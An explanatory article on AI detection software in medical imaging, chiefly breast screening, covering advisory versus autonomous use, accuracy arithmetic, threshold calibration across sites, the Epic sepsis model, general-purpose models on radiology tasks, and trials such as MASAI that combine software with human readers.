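# AI detection with human checking in medicine: when software advises and when it decides

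## The difference between detecting, checking and deciding

Computer-aided detection is the use of software to find possible signs of disease in medical data, most often in images such as X-rays, CT scans and photographs of the retina. Current systems rely on machine learning. Developers train a model on large numbers of images with an established diagnosis, and the trained model then gives each new case a score, which is higher when disease looks more likely. In most places that use these systems, a clinician looks at the case before anything happens to the patient. In a few, the output goes into a referral or a result without review. The quality of the detector matters either way, but an error usually does much less harm when someone able to catch it reviews the case first. Much of the disagreement about medical AI is therefore about what people do after the software has run.

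### One mammogram, from exposure to letter

Breast screening is a useful example because screening programmes separate steps that run together in ordinary practice. A woman of 56 without symptoms might accept an invitation from a European programme that has added AI to its reading of mammograms (details vary by country). A radiographer, who operates the X-ray machine, takes two views of each breast, checks the four images for blur or missing tissue, and repeats any that fail. This check covers only image quality, and nobody has looked for cancer yet.

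The images go to an archive, where the detector processes them and produces a score. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the software flags the examination as possibly abnormal. Many products also mark the suspicious area on the image. The manufacturer or the programme chose the threshold in advance for all women, so one decision affecting this woman was made before she arrived.

After the software, clinicians called readers, usually radiologists, interpret the images. European programmes usually practise double reading, in which two readers interpret every screening image. Each reader does two jobs that are easy to confuse. They detect when they search the images for anything suspicious, as the software does. They check when they look at a place the software marked and judge, for example, that it is a harmless overlap of normal tissue. Each reader then records an opinion, either "normal"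 or "recall", which means calling the woman back for further tests. These opinions become a decision about the woman only when the two readers agree, or when a third reader or a consensus meeting settles their disagreement.

The remaining steps carry out the decision. After a recall, staff at an assessment clinic take more images and perhaps a needle sample, which a pathologist examines. After a normal reading, an office system produces the result letter, and the programme invites the woman again in two or three years. Nobody who handles the letter looks at the images. If the software and both readers missed a cancer, doctors may later diagnose it as an interval cancer, meaning one found after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screen.

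If the programme now removes the readers and connects the detector to the letter system, the score alone determines which letter she gets, even though the images, the score and the threshold are unchanged.

### True and false flags

A flag can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one. The numbers below are invented but plausible for 10,000 screened women, 60 of whom have cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
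|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 (true flags) | 994 (false flags) | 1,048 |
| Not flagged | 6 (missed cancers) | 8,946 (correctly left alone) | 8,952 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, here 54 of 60, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, here 8,946 of 9,940, also 90%. False flags far outnumber true ones because prevalence, the share of people examined who have the disease, is only 0.6%. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are diseased, is 54 of 1,048, or about 5%.

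A human checker sees the false flags and can dismiss them, but nothing marks the missed cancers. A reader who opens only the flagged examinations will look at 1,048 women and cannot find the six missed cancers, while a reader who interprets all 10,000 examinations might. People use the phrase "a doctor checks the output" for both arrangements.

### What the software is for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, groups radiology software by function. Flanders lists the groups in *Medical Imaging*, slides for a National Academies workshop in April 2026. Detection software (CADe) marks a place on the scan and leaves the reader to say what is there. Diagnosis software (CADx) characterises a lesion, for instance by estimating how likely a breast mass is to be malignant. Some products do both. Triage software (CADt) reorders the worklist, the queue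 of scans waiting for a reader, so that a suspected brain haemorrhage moves to the top. Triage is meant to affect only how soon a reader sees a scan, and the gain can be modest. Flanders cites a 2023 evaluation by Rothenberg and colleagues of triage for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. Scans with a clot waited about five minutes less, and the radiologists' accuracy did not improve.

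Software that issues a result decides the next step for the patient, without marking anything for a reader to consider. *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (ACP, 2018) describes an eye-screening program with two possible outputs: refer the patient to an eye care professional, or rescreen in 12 months.

Marking came first. Flanders dates the first FDA-cleared imaging AI device to 1998. This was R2 Technology's ImageChecker, which marked places on mammograms for a radiologist to look at again. The FDA's list of AI devices includes one older device, the 1995 system PAPNET for rescreening cervical smears, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA authorised no more than six AI devices a year until 2016, when the numbers began to climb. On 11 April 2018 it permitted the marketing of the eye-screening program IDx-DR. Healio's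 *FDA allows marketing of IDx-DR artificial intelligence device for diabetic retinopathy detection* (2018) reported that IDx-DR was the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician having to interpret the results.

The FDA updated its list of AI-based medical devices on 4 September 2026, according to the log in FDA's *CDRH New* (2026). Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 devices on the list at that point, of which 1,230 (76%) were in radiology. The year 2025 added 335 devices, compared with 65 in 2018. Infrastructure may explain much of radiology's lead. In GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), Pouyan Golshani points to digital images, common file standards and systems that already carried scans to the reader, although the study of the list he led did not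 test that explanation.

The FDA compiles the list behind these totals, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and warns that it is not comprehensive. The radiology total includes software that sharpens images or measures organs as well as detectors. An authorised device can be sold, but it may not have been tested on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of all 1,357 devices cleared by early December 2025 and could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial. Three had been evaluated on outcomes that patients would notice, such as death, illness or readmission.

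### Where advice ends

Hospitals can use products with the same function in different ways. These uses can mostly be distinguished by whether the output takes effect on the patient if nobody does anything more.

The use is advisory if a person must decide on each case before the output affects the patient. The flag on the mammogram is advisory because the woman would receive no letter if neither reader acted. The use is autonomous if the output takes effect when nobody acts. For example, a programme might send a letter reporting a normal result after 48 hours to every woman with a low score unless a reader objects. This use is autonomous even though readers can intervene and the manufacturer might well describe them as overseeing the system.

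Triage software advises on diagnosis but decides the order in which scans are read. No scan gets a diagnosis until a reader opens it, but the new order takes effect without anyone's consent, and a patient whose scan moves down waits longer. The delay hardly matters in a department that clears its list every hour, but it might matter a great deal in one with a backlog of several weeks. If the department stops reading the bottom of the list, the software has in practice issued those patients a result. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the software advises or decides for each output in its setting, rather than once for the whole product.

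The weakness of this question is that a click counts as doing something. A radiologist might face 300 examinations that the software has labelled normal, with one button that signs them all. No letters would go out without the click, so on a literal reading the use is advisory, yet the radiologist has not judged any of the 300 cases individually. A human check is a qualified person's judgement of one case, made with the information, time and authority to reject the software's output. A radiologist who cannot open the earlier mammograms lacks the information, one with four seconds per case lacks the time, and one who needs a supervisor's approval to overrule the software, but never gets it, lacks the authority. Under such conditions the use is autonomous, although the radiologist's signature may settle who answers for an error.

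Even a specialist who can check the software's output may drift into approving it without checking. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output when other evidence shows it is wrong, or to miss what the software did not flag. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses pathologists who count plasma cells in bone marrow to diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Their task is demanding, they work under time pressure, and the software's official approval gives it authority. Gitau adds that specialists who hand over the routine cases may gradually lose the skill to notice when the software is wrong, and so end up only "nominally in the loop". Gitau argues from these working conditions and does not measure the effect, but the argument shows how software meant to advise could end up deciding while the written procedure stays the same.

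Outsiders would struggle to spot the change, because a signed report looks much the same whether or not the signer studied the images. At the workshop where Flanders spoke, Peter McCaffrey of the University of Texas Medical Branch warned that AI tools may fill in parts of a record before a physician has fully reviewed the case, and that the record can look complete while still containing errors. Judy Gichoya of Emory University, also at the workshop, noted that a standard electronic format for diagnostic reports has no field for AI assistance.

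### Between the extremes

The FDA has outlined a finer scale than advisory versus autonomous. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use models to produce open-ended output such as text. The agency stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, but the scale suits image software just as well. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists its levels: information that points to no particular action (such as a cardiovascular risk score), information that directs action (such as urging someone to seek emergency care), action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The FDA paper also ranks devices by the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output. Software that prescribes an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat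 therefore ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if both act autonomously. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how these rankings relate to the existing legal classes of device.

The FDA also looks at substance when it judges how strongly an output pushes someone to act. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency suggests that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive. The reasoning is similar to the point about signatures, since attaching a stock phrase to an output does not change what happens next. It also exposes a gap in the simple question above. A patient who reads "go to the emergency department" decides whether to go, so a person stands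 between the output and its effect, but that person usually cannot judge whether the software is right.

The remaining grades differ in when the human check happens. In the strictest, a person checks the output before it takes effect. In a looser one, a person reviews all or a sample of the software's decisions afterwards. Reviewing every case afterwards can work nearly as well as checking beforehand if the effect is slow and easy to reverse. A reader who opens the mammogram the day after a false "normal" letter can still recall the woman, though she will receive a distressing second letter. Review a day after an incision or a drug injection would be useless.

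Reviewing a sample does much less for the individual. In the table above, the software left 8,952 women unflagged, six of whom had cancer. If reviewers read a random 5% of those examinations, or about 448, the chance that they see none of the six is 0.95 to the sixth power, or roughly 74%. Over a long enough period, the sample will show how often the software misses cancers, but most of the women whose cancers it missed will not be in the sample.

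That arithmetic matters for an approach on which the FDA has asked for comment. The agency would accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including review of sampled outputs by independent clinicians. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers through FDA review, favours this approach. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of the software in one population, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. That argument is persuasive for frequent errors. But if clinicians review only a small random share of outputs, it would take a large number of patients to reveal rare misses like the six cancers.

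## How an image becomes a flag

### From pixels to a score

A digital mammogram is a grid of several million numbers, each recording the brightness of one point. Many imaging detectors process this grid with a convolutional network, whose first layer slides small filters, each a few pixels wide, across the image. A filter multiplies the brightness values beneath it by a set of weights and adds up the results. Some sets of weights give high totals along edges and others at bright specks. Later layers apply further filters to these totals and so respond to combinations, such as a cluster of specks or several lines that converge on one point. The last layer combines the results into a single number x and typically converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)). An x of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and an x of 3 gives about 0.95.

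A program sets the weights during training. It compares the scores with the established diagnoses and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, images of cancers tend to score higher than images of healthy breasts. Developers then usually freeze the weights. This procedure does not guarantee that the network relies on signs of disease, and it may rely partly on something incidental, such as the typical contrast of one hospital's machine.

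ProFound AI, a commercial detector, gives each mammogram a score of up to 100. The score places the mammogram on a scale that the manufacturer built from its own database, so a score of 67 does not mean a 67% chance of cancer. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) studied the software's scores on 22,673 Swiss screening examinations. The median score was 7. Among the 115 cancers that the programme's readers had found, the median was 67, but a quarter scored about 37 or less. At a threshold of 23, the software flags every mammogram that scores 23 or more.

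### Two overlapping curves

Some healthy women score higher than some women with cancer, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Signal detection theory, which radar researchers and psychologists developed to describe how people and machines pick out faint signals from noise, gives a simple model of the problem. It draws the scores as two bell curves, one for healthy cases with mean μ₀ and one for diseased cases with a higher mean μ₁. If both curves have the same standard deviation σ, their separation is

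d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

The separation between the score curves for diseased and healthy cases is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Sensitivity is the share of the diseased curve above the threshold for flagging an image, and specificity is the share of the healthy curve below it. Raising the threshold increases specificity but lowers sensitivity. It doesn't change d′, which only a better detector or more informative images can increase.

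We can estimate d′ from a detector's published sensitivity and specificity. The formula is d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity), where z(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share p of a bell curve to lie below it. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.6.

Calculating d′ helps identify results that look good only because the threshold is low. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, on X-rays of children's wrists. GPT-4o flagged 427 of 500 patients with a fracture (85%), but it also flagged 428 of 500 without one, so its d′ was zero and its flags carried no information. A network trained for the task found only 75% of the fractures, but its specificity was 89%, which gives a d′ of about 1.9.

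A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy cases flagged (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the two-curve model, a d′ of 2.6 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97.

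A detector's AUC and sensitivity depend on which cases count as diseased. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), who included Google researchers, ran Google's mammography detector on the images of 115,973 British women. Counting only the cancers found at that screening round, the AUC was 0.978 and the sensitivity 91%. When they also counted cancers diagnosed over the following 39 months, the sensitivity was 54%, against 44% for the first human reader. Some of the added cancers were probably invisible or absent on the day of the screen, so neither figure is the true sensitivity. A comparison between two products means little unless both used the same follow-up.

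### What a flag is worth

The positive predictive value (PPV) of a flag follows from the prevalence p, the sensitivity Se and the specificity Sp. Among N screened women, the software produces N × p × Se true flags and N × (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) false ones. Dividing the true flags by all flags cancels N and leaves

PPV = (p × Se) / (p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)).

Suppose 70 of 10,000 screened women have cancer. This is close to the rate in Kelly and colleagues' data, where screening found cancer in 876 of 115,973 women. The table compares two thresholds.

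| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| True flags | 63 | 56 |
| Missed cancers | 7 | 14 |
| False flags | 993 | 298 |
| Positive predictive value | 6% | 16% |

(Both columns can describe one detector if the scores of cancers spread about 1.4 times as widely as those of healthy women. With equally wide curves, the higher threshold would find about 75% of cancers instead of 80%.)

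Moving to the higher threshold spares 695 healthy women a false flag but misses seven more cancers. That is about 99 false flags avoided for each extra cancer missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a flag. If a radiologist only looks again, the 695 flags take up some hours of work. If each one triggers a recall, hundreds of healthy women return for more images, some have a needle biopsy, and most worry while they wait. If a flag led straight to treatment, the consequences would be different. The seven women whose cancers are missed get a later diagnosis. For some, treatment will be harder or less likely to succeed, while others may have slow cancers that would never have harmed them.

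Researchers often avoid this judgement by choosing the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index gives a percentage point of each measure equal weight, but in this example a point of sensitivity is 0.7 women and a point of specificity is 99.3. One missed cancer therefore counts the same as about 142 false flags. That ratio may be defensible, but it comes from the prevalence and not from anyone's view of the harms. The index is higher at the lower threshold, at 0.80 compared with 0.77. Blum and colleagues used the index to choose their threshold of 23, which flagged 18.6% of the Swiss women, whereas the programme's readers had recalled 3.1%.

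Prevalence also affects how likely a flag is to be true, even if the detector stays the same. If the same software, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, ran in a clinic where one woman in ten had cancer, half its flags would be true instead of 6%. Its sensitivity would probably change too, because women who come to a clinic with a lump tend to have larger and more obvious cancers than women at screening. Figures from a hospital study can therefore be too high for a screening programme, both for sensitivity and for the share of flags that are true.

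### Why performance changes between sites

The scores also depend on the machine that took the image. The Swiss programme used equipment from three manufacturers, and Blum and colleagues compared a single threshold of 23 with thresholds fitted to each machine.

| Machine | Median score | Flagged at 23 | Sensitivity at 23 | Fitted threshold | Sensitivity at fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
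| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 87.8% |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 90.5% |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 77.1% |

The women differed little between machines, and the gap in scores remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and family history. An executive at iCAD, which makes the software, told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain why Philips images scored so low. Fitted thresholds cut the overall share of flagged women from 18.6% to 12.7%. Even so, the software found 27 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machine, while double reading had found 33. The numbers are small, and the comparison favours the readers because a woman whom the software flagged but the readers did not recall counted as healthy unless a cancer appeared within a year.

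A new threshold will fix a poor result at a new site if both curves have shifted up or down together, but not if they have moved closer together.

Kelly and colleagues saw a clear case of the first when they ran Google's detector silently at 12 London screening sites in 2023. They had set the threshold using images from 2016. The software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, about two to three times the first reader's rate. The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so the software ranked the women equally well and only the threshold was wrong. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

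*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a more extreme case, in which a regional programme in the UK applied the vendor's threshold and got a recall rate of 48.3%. Local calibration brought it down to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment, even though the detector had not changed. Testing a detector only at purchase therefore covers only the equipment and software the hospital has at that time.

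### The Epic sepsis alert

The same problems arise without any images. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one of the best-known outside tests, which found that the model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported from its own tests.

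Part of the trouble may have been that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect infection, so a score that rises afterwards gives them little new information. In 2022 Epic replaced the model with a second version, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version did better at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

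Even with better ranking, the score needed different thresholds at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At those thresholds, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis at Michigan and 25% at Emory, even though sepsis was slightly more common at Michigan. Emory's percentage was higher because its specificity was 94%, compared with 83% at Michigan.

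The 60% is also generous. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If these cases count as missed, the sensitivity there falls to about 42%. Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organisations were still using the older model in August 2025.

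### What a flag leaves out

A flag means that a score for one trained target reached the threshold. That score leaves out much of what matters for the patient. Suppose the software flags a distorted patch in a 69-year-old woman's breast. The patch may be a scar from an earlier operation, and 6.7% of the women in the Swiss programme had reported breast surgery. Older images would show whether the patch had changed, but ProFound AI cannot compare a mammogram with earlier ones. A detector trained only on breast cancer does not identify other diseases that might show on the same image. The flag also does not show whether a woman with severe heart failure could withstand surgery or would live long enough to benefit from it.

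Kelly and colleagues' results suggest how much earlier images matter. Among women attending for the first time, who have no earlier images, Google's detector would have recalled 7.1%, while the first reader recalled 11.8%. Among women with previous screens, the detector would have recalled more than the readers did. Readers may have used the old images to dismiss harmless findings, although the study did not isolate that effect. The detector also could not give a reason for a recall, although the screening service's computer system required one each time. A reader who has some of this missing context can supply it.

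### General-purpose models in 2026

General-purpose multimodal models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, accept text along with images, so they can take a patient's history into account. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) gave four of these models questions from the exam that Japanese radiologists sit after at least five years of training. One question showed a pregnant woman's ovarian cyst with a nodule that resembled cancer. Gemini 3 Pro considered both the nodule's appearance and the pregnancy and correctly chose a benign diagnosis. Two of five newly qualified radiologists got it wrong. On the 2025 exam, Gemini 3 Pro scored 88% and the five radiologists scored 65% to 83%, based on answers they reconstructed three months later.

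However, exam scores overstate how well these models interpret images. Across all 327 questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 85.3% correctly with the images and 74.3% without them, so most of its score did not depend on interpreting an image. Its score on the 2025 exam paper dropped when the researchers swapped in pictures from other questions, so it did use the images to some extent. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) raises the same concern about chest X-rays.

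Results are weaker when everything depends on the image. *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* (Alarifi, Aloufi and colleagues, 2026) used 100 mammograms from women referred for biopsy. ChatGPT-5.2 caught 95.1% of the cancers and the radiologists 82.0%, but its specificity was only 10.3%, compared with 56.4% for the radiologists. Its d′ was about 0.4 and theirs 1.1, so its higher sensitivity came from flagging nearly everyone. It named the correct breast in only 61% of the cancer cases, where chance would give 50%. In *Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging*, GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction, detecting 5 of 35 cases of cancer spread to abdominal lymph nodes while radiologists detected 20, so a hospital cannot assume that such models will always err on the side of caution.

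Newer models have narrowed the gap on some tests. On the first version of Radiology's Last Exam, a set of deliberately difficult cases, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported a score of 51% for the model in November 2025, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists. The second version also scores confidence. A confident error loses as many points as a confident correct answer earns, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and Claude Fable 5, the best of 16 models, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone. On more routine material, *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* (Çapar,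 Hasırcı and colleagues, 2026) found that two specialists detected 89.5% and 91.6% of incidental findings on dental X-rays, while three general-purpose models detected between 75.1% and 83.1%.

Specialised systems still tend to outperform general-purpose models on the tasks they were built for. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a radiology model, reports that no general-purpose model passed any of its mock papers for the UK radiology fellowship exam. The developer has an interest in that result, but independent evidence on a newer model supports the same conclusion. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, could locate the pancreas on a CT scan but was worse than dedicated models at locating findings on two-dimensional medical images. In pathology and microscopy, Astra and five other general models scored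 between 14.1 and 23.8, compared with 57.1 for specialised models and 82.0 for people.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven general-purpose systems 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic. Only 47 of the 224 answers (21%) passed. That rate is a poor guide to performance in ordinary work, because the researchers picked cases with features they expected to defeat the models and reported no human scores. They also warn that a second model is rarely an independent check on the first, because most systems chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since several of the wrong options were answers the systems had already given in the open-ended version. Across all cases, pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts, compared with the 66.8% expected if they failed independently. The overlap is modest on average, but all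 seven systems missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray, so checking one system against another would not have caught it.

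## How AI and human readers are combined, and what trials found

A reader who knows the patient's history can dismiss many false flags, but only on examinations they open. In the earlier example of 10,000 screened women, 70 of whom have cancer, software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 63 women with cancer and 993 without. If a reader looks only at the flagged examinations, confirms 90% of the true flags and rejects 90% of the false ones, the programme recalls about 57 women with cancer and about 99 without. Over a third of the recalled women have cancer, compared with 6% of the flagged women.

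The human check removed nearly 900 false alarms but found no additional cancers. Of the 13 missed cancers, the reader wrongly dismissed six, which a better reader might have caught. The software did not flag the other seven, so nobody looked at those images. In the screening trials below, at least one reader interprets every examination, which would give those seven women another chance of having their cancer found.

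### Requiring both or accepting either

If the reader interprets all 10,000 examinations, the programme has to combine two opinions on each. The software has sensitivity Se₁ and specificity Sp₁, and the reader has Se₂ and Sp₂. If their errors are independent, so that a miss by one does not change the chance that the other will miss, the combined sensitivity and specificity can be calculated by multiplication.

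If the programme recalls a woman only when both are suspicious:

Se = Se₁ × Se₂ and Sp = 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

If it recalls her when either is suspicious:

Se = 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) and Sp = Sp₁ × Sp₂

With 90% for all four values, the 10,000 women fare as follows.

| | Software alone | Both must agree | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| Specificity | 90% | 99% | 81% |
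| Cancers found | 63 | 57 | 69 |
| Cancers missed | 7 | 13 | 1 |
| Healthy women recalled | 993 | 99 | 1,887 |

The middle column matches the reader who saw only flagged cases. If the AI and the reader must both agree to recall a patient, having the reader check the unflagged images does not change the result, because the reader's suspicion alone would not lead to a recall.

Programmes often apply the two rules in turn. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a German programme in which suspicion from either reader sends an examination to a consensus conference. About 118 of every 1,000 examinations went to conference, and about 42 ended in a recall. Accepting either opinion catches more cancers, and the conference then removes most of the false alarms.

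### Shared blind spots

Two readings of the same image are rarely independent. For example, a cancer hidden in dense tissue is hard for both people and software to detect. Let Se₁ and Se₂ be the sensitivities of the two readers, human or software, and let c be the share of cancers that both find beyond what independence predicts. The combined sensitivity is Se₁Se₂ + c if both must flag a cancer and Se₁ + Se₂ − Se₁Se₂ − c if either is enough.

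Suppose neither the software nor the reader can detect five of the 70 cancers, and each independently misses two of the other 65. Both still have 90% sensitivity, but accepting a flag from either one now finds 65 cancers instead of 69. Requiring both to agree finds 61 instead of 57, because they disagree less often about real cancers. If both also tend to flag the same harmless features, such as old scars, requiring agreement removes fewer false recalls than the formula predicts. The reader in the opening example might therefore struggle to reject 90% of the false flags, because the healthy women flagged by the software are the ones whose images look most like cancer.

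*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites retrospective studies that give some evidence of how much the errors of software and human readers overlap. The studies tested Transpara, the software used in the trial that the paper reports. Its highest score group contained 87% to 90% of the cancers that readers had found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers, which the readers had not found. If the errors were independent, the two figures would be about the same.

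Some interval cancers could not be seen at screening, so part of that gap is not due to blind spots. Reviews of old mammograms found highly suspicious signs in only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers. Still, the highest score group covers only about a tenth of examinations, so 45% is far better than chance. Google's detector, at its own threshold, flagged 25% of interval cancers in the British data of Kelly and colleagues. The software can therefore find some cancers that readers miss, though far fewer than its overall sensitivity suggests.

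### Marks shown during reading

In the oldest arrangement, a person reads every examination with the software's marks visible. The reader and the software can each find cancers the other misses. The marks can also mislead the reader, so some systems show them only after the reader has looked at the unmarked image.

The first commercial software of this kind, such as the ImageChecker of 1998, has a poor record. In 2007 Fenton and colleagues reported what happened after clinics introduced it. As Lång and colleagues summarise the results, detection of in situ cancers, which have not grown beyond the duct or lobule where they began, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms. That 34% rise could have been chance (p = 0.09), and detection of invasive cancers did not rise. Studies of the software also found more false positives and higher costs. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues found no evidence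 that it significantly improved screening with digital mammograms. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* cites an estimate that the software cost over $400 million a year.

Newer software does better, at least in tests. *ESR Essentials* (2025), a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes an experiment in which the software's marks raised readers' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. Reading took about as long with the marks as without them. Such experiments are a weak guide to daily practice because they usually contain many more cancers than a screening list, and the readers' answers don't affect patients' care.

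A Spanish study of 11,998 women, which came closer to practice, compared women screened using AI-supported double reading with matched women screened earlier without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that, on ordinary mammograms, the detection rate was 8.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while the recall rate was 6.6% with AI and 6.2% without. Because the two groups were screened at different times, something other than the software may explain part of the difference.

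Marking also has support outside radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds that the evidence of benefit is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, where it includes randomised trials.

### AI as an independent second reader

The software can instead replace one of the two readers. The remaining reader interprets every examination without seeing the software's result, and if either flags an examination, it goes to a consensus meeting. Each can catch cancers the other misses, but a cancer is still missed if neither flags it, or if the software flags it and the readers at the meeting dismiss the flag.

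In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women that Dembrower and colleagues published in 2023, two radiologists and the software all assessed each examination, so the researchers could compare different combinations on the same women. One radiologist plus the software found 11 more cancers than two radiologists, an increase of 4% (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%), and led to 4% fewer recalls. Two radiologists with the software as a third reader also did better than two radiologists alone, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026).

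Fredrik Strand, the study's senior author, told the radiology news site AuntMinnie that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads", as *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reported. The study supports replacing one of the two reads, but two radiologists still read every woman's images. In the UK data, Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with Google's detector. Reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%, but a simulation has to assume what readers would have decided about women whom only the software flagged.

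### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

Software can also determine how many readers an examination gets. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), paid for by Swedish public and charitable funds, tested this in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading once their images were in the archive, and its analysis included all but 19 of the women.

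Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark the images, but radiologists were told to switch on the marks only after reading the images without them. They were also told to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

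A radiologist still saw every image, but about 92% of examinations in the AI group had one reader instead of two. If the AI gave a cancer a low score, only one radiologist had a chance to notice it. An earlier meta-analysis had found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, so the researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women. Detection rose, but they could have halted the trial if it had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women.

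| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
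| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

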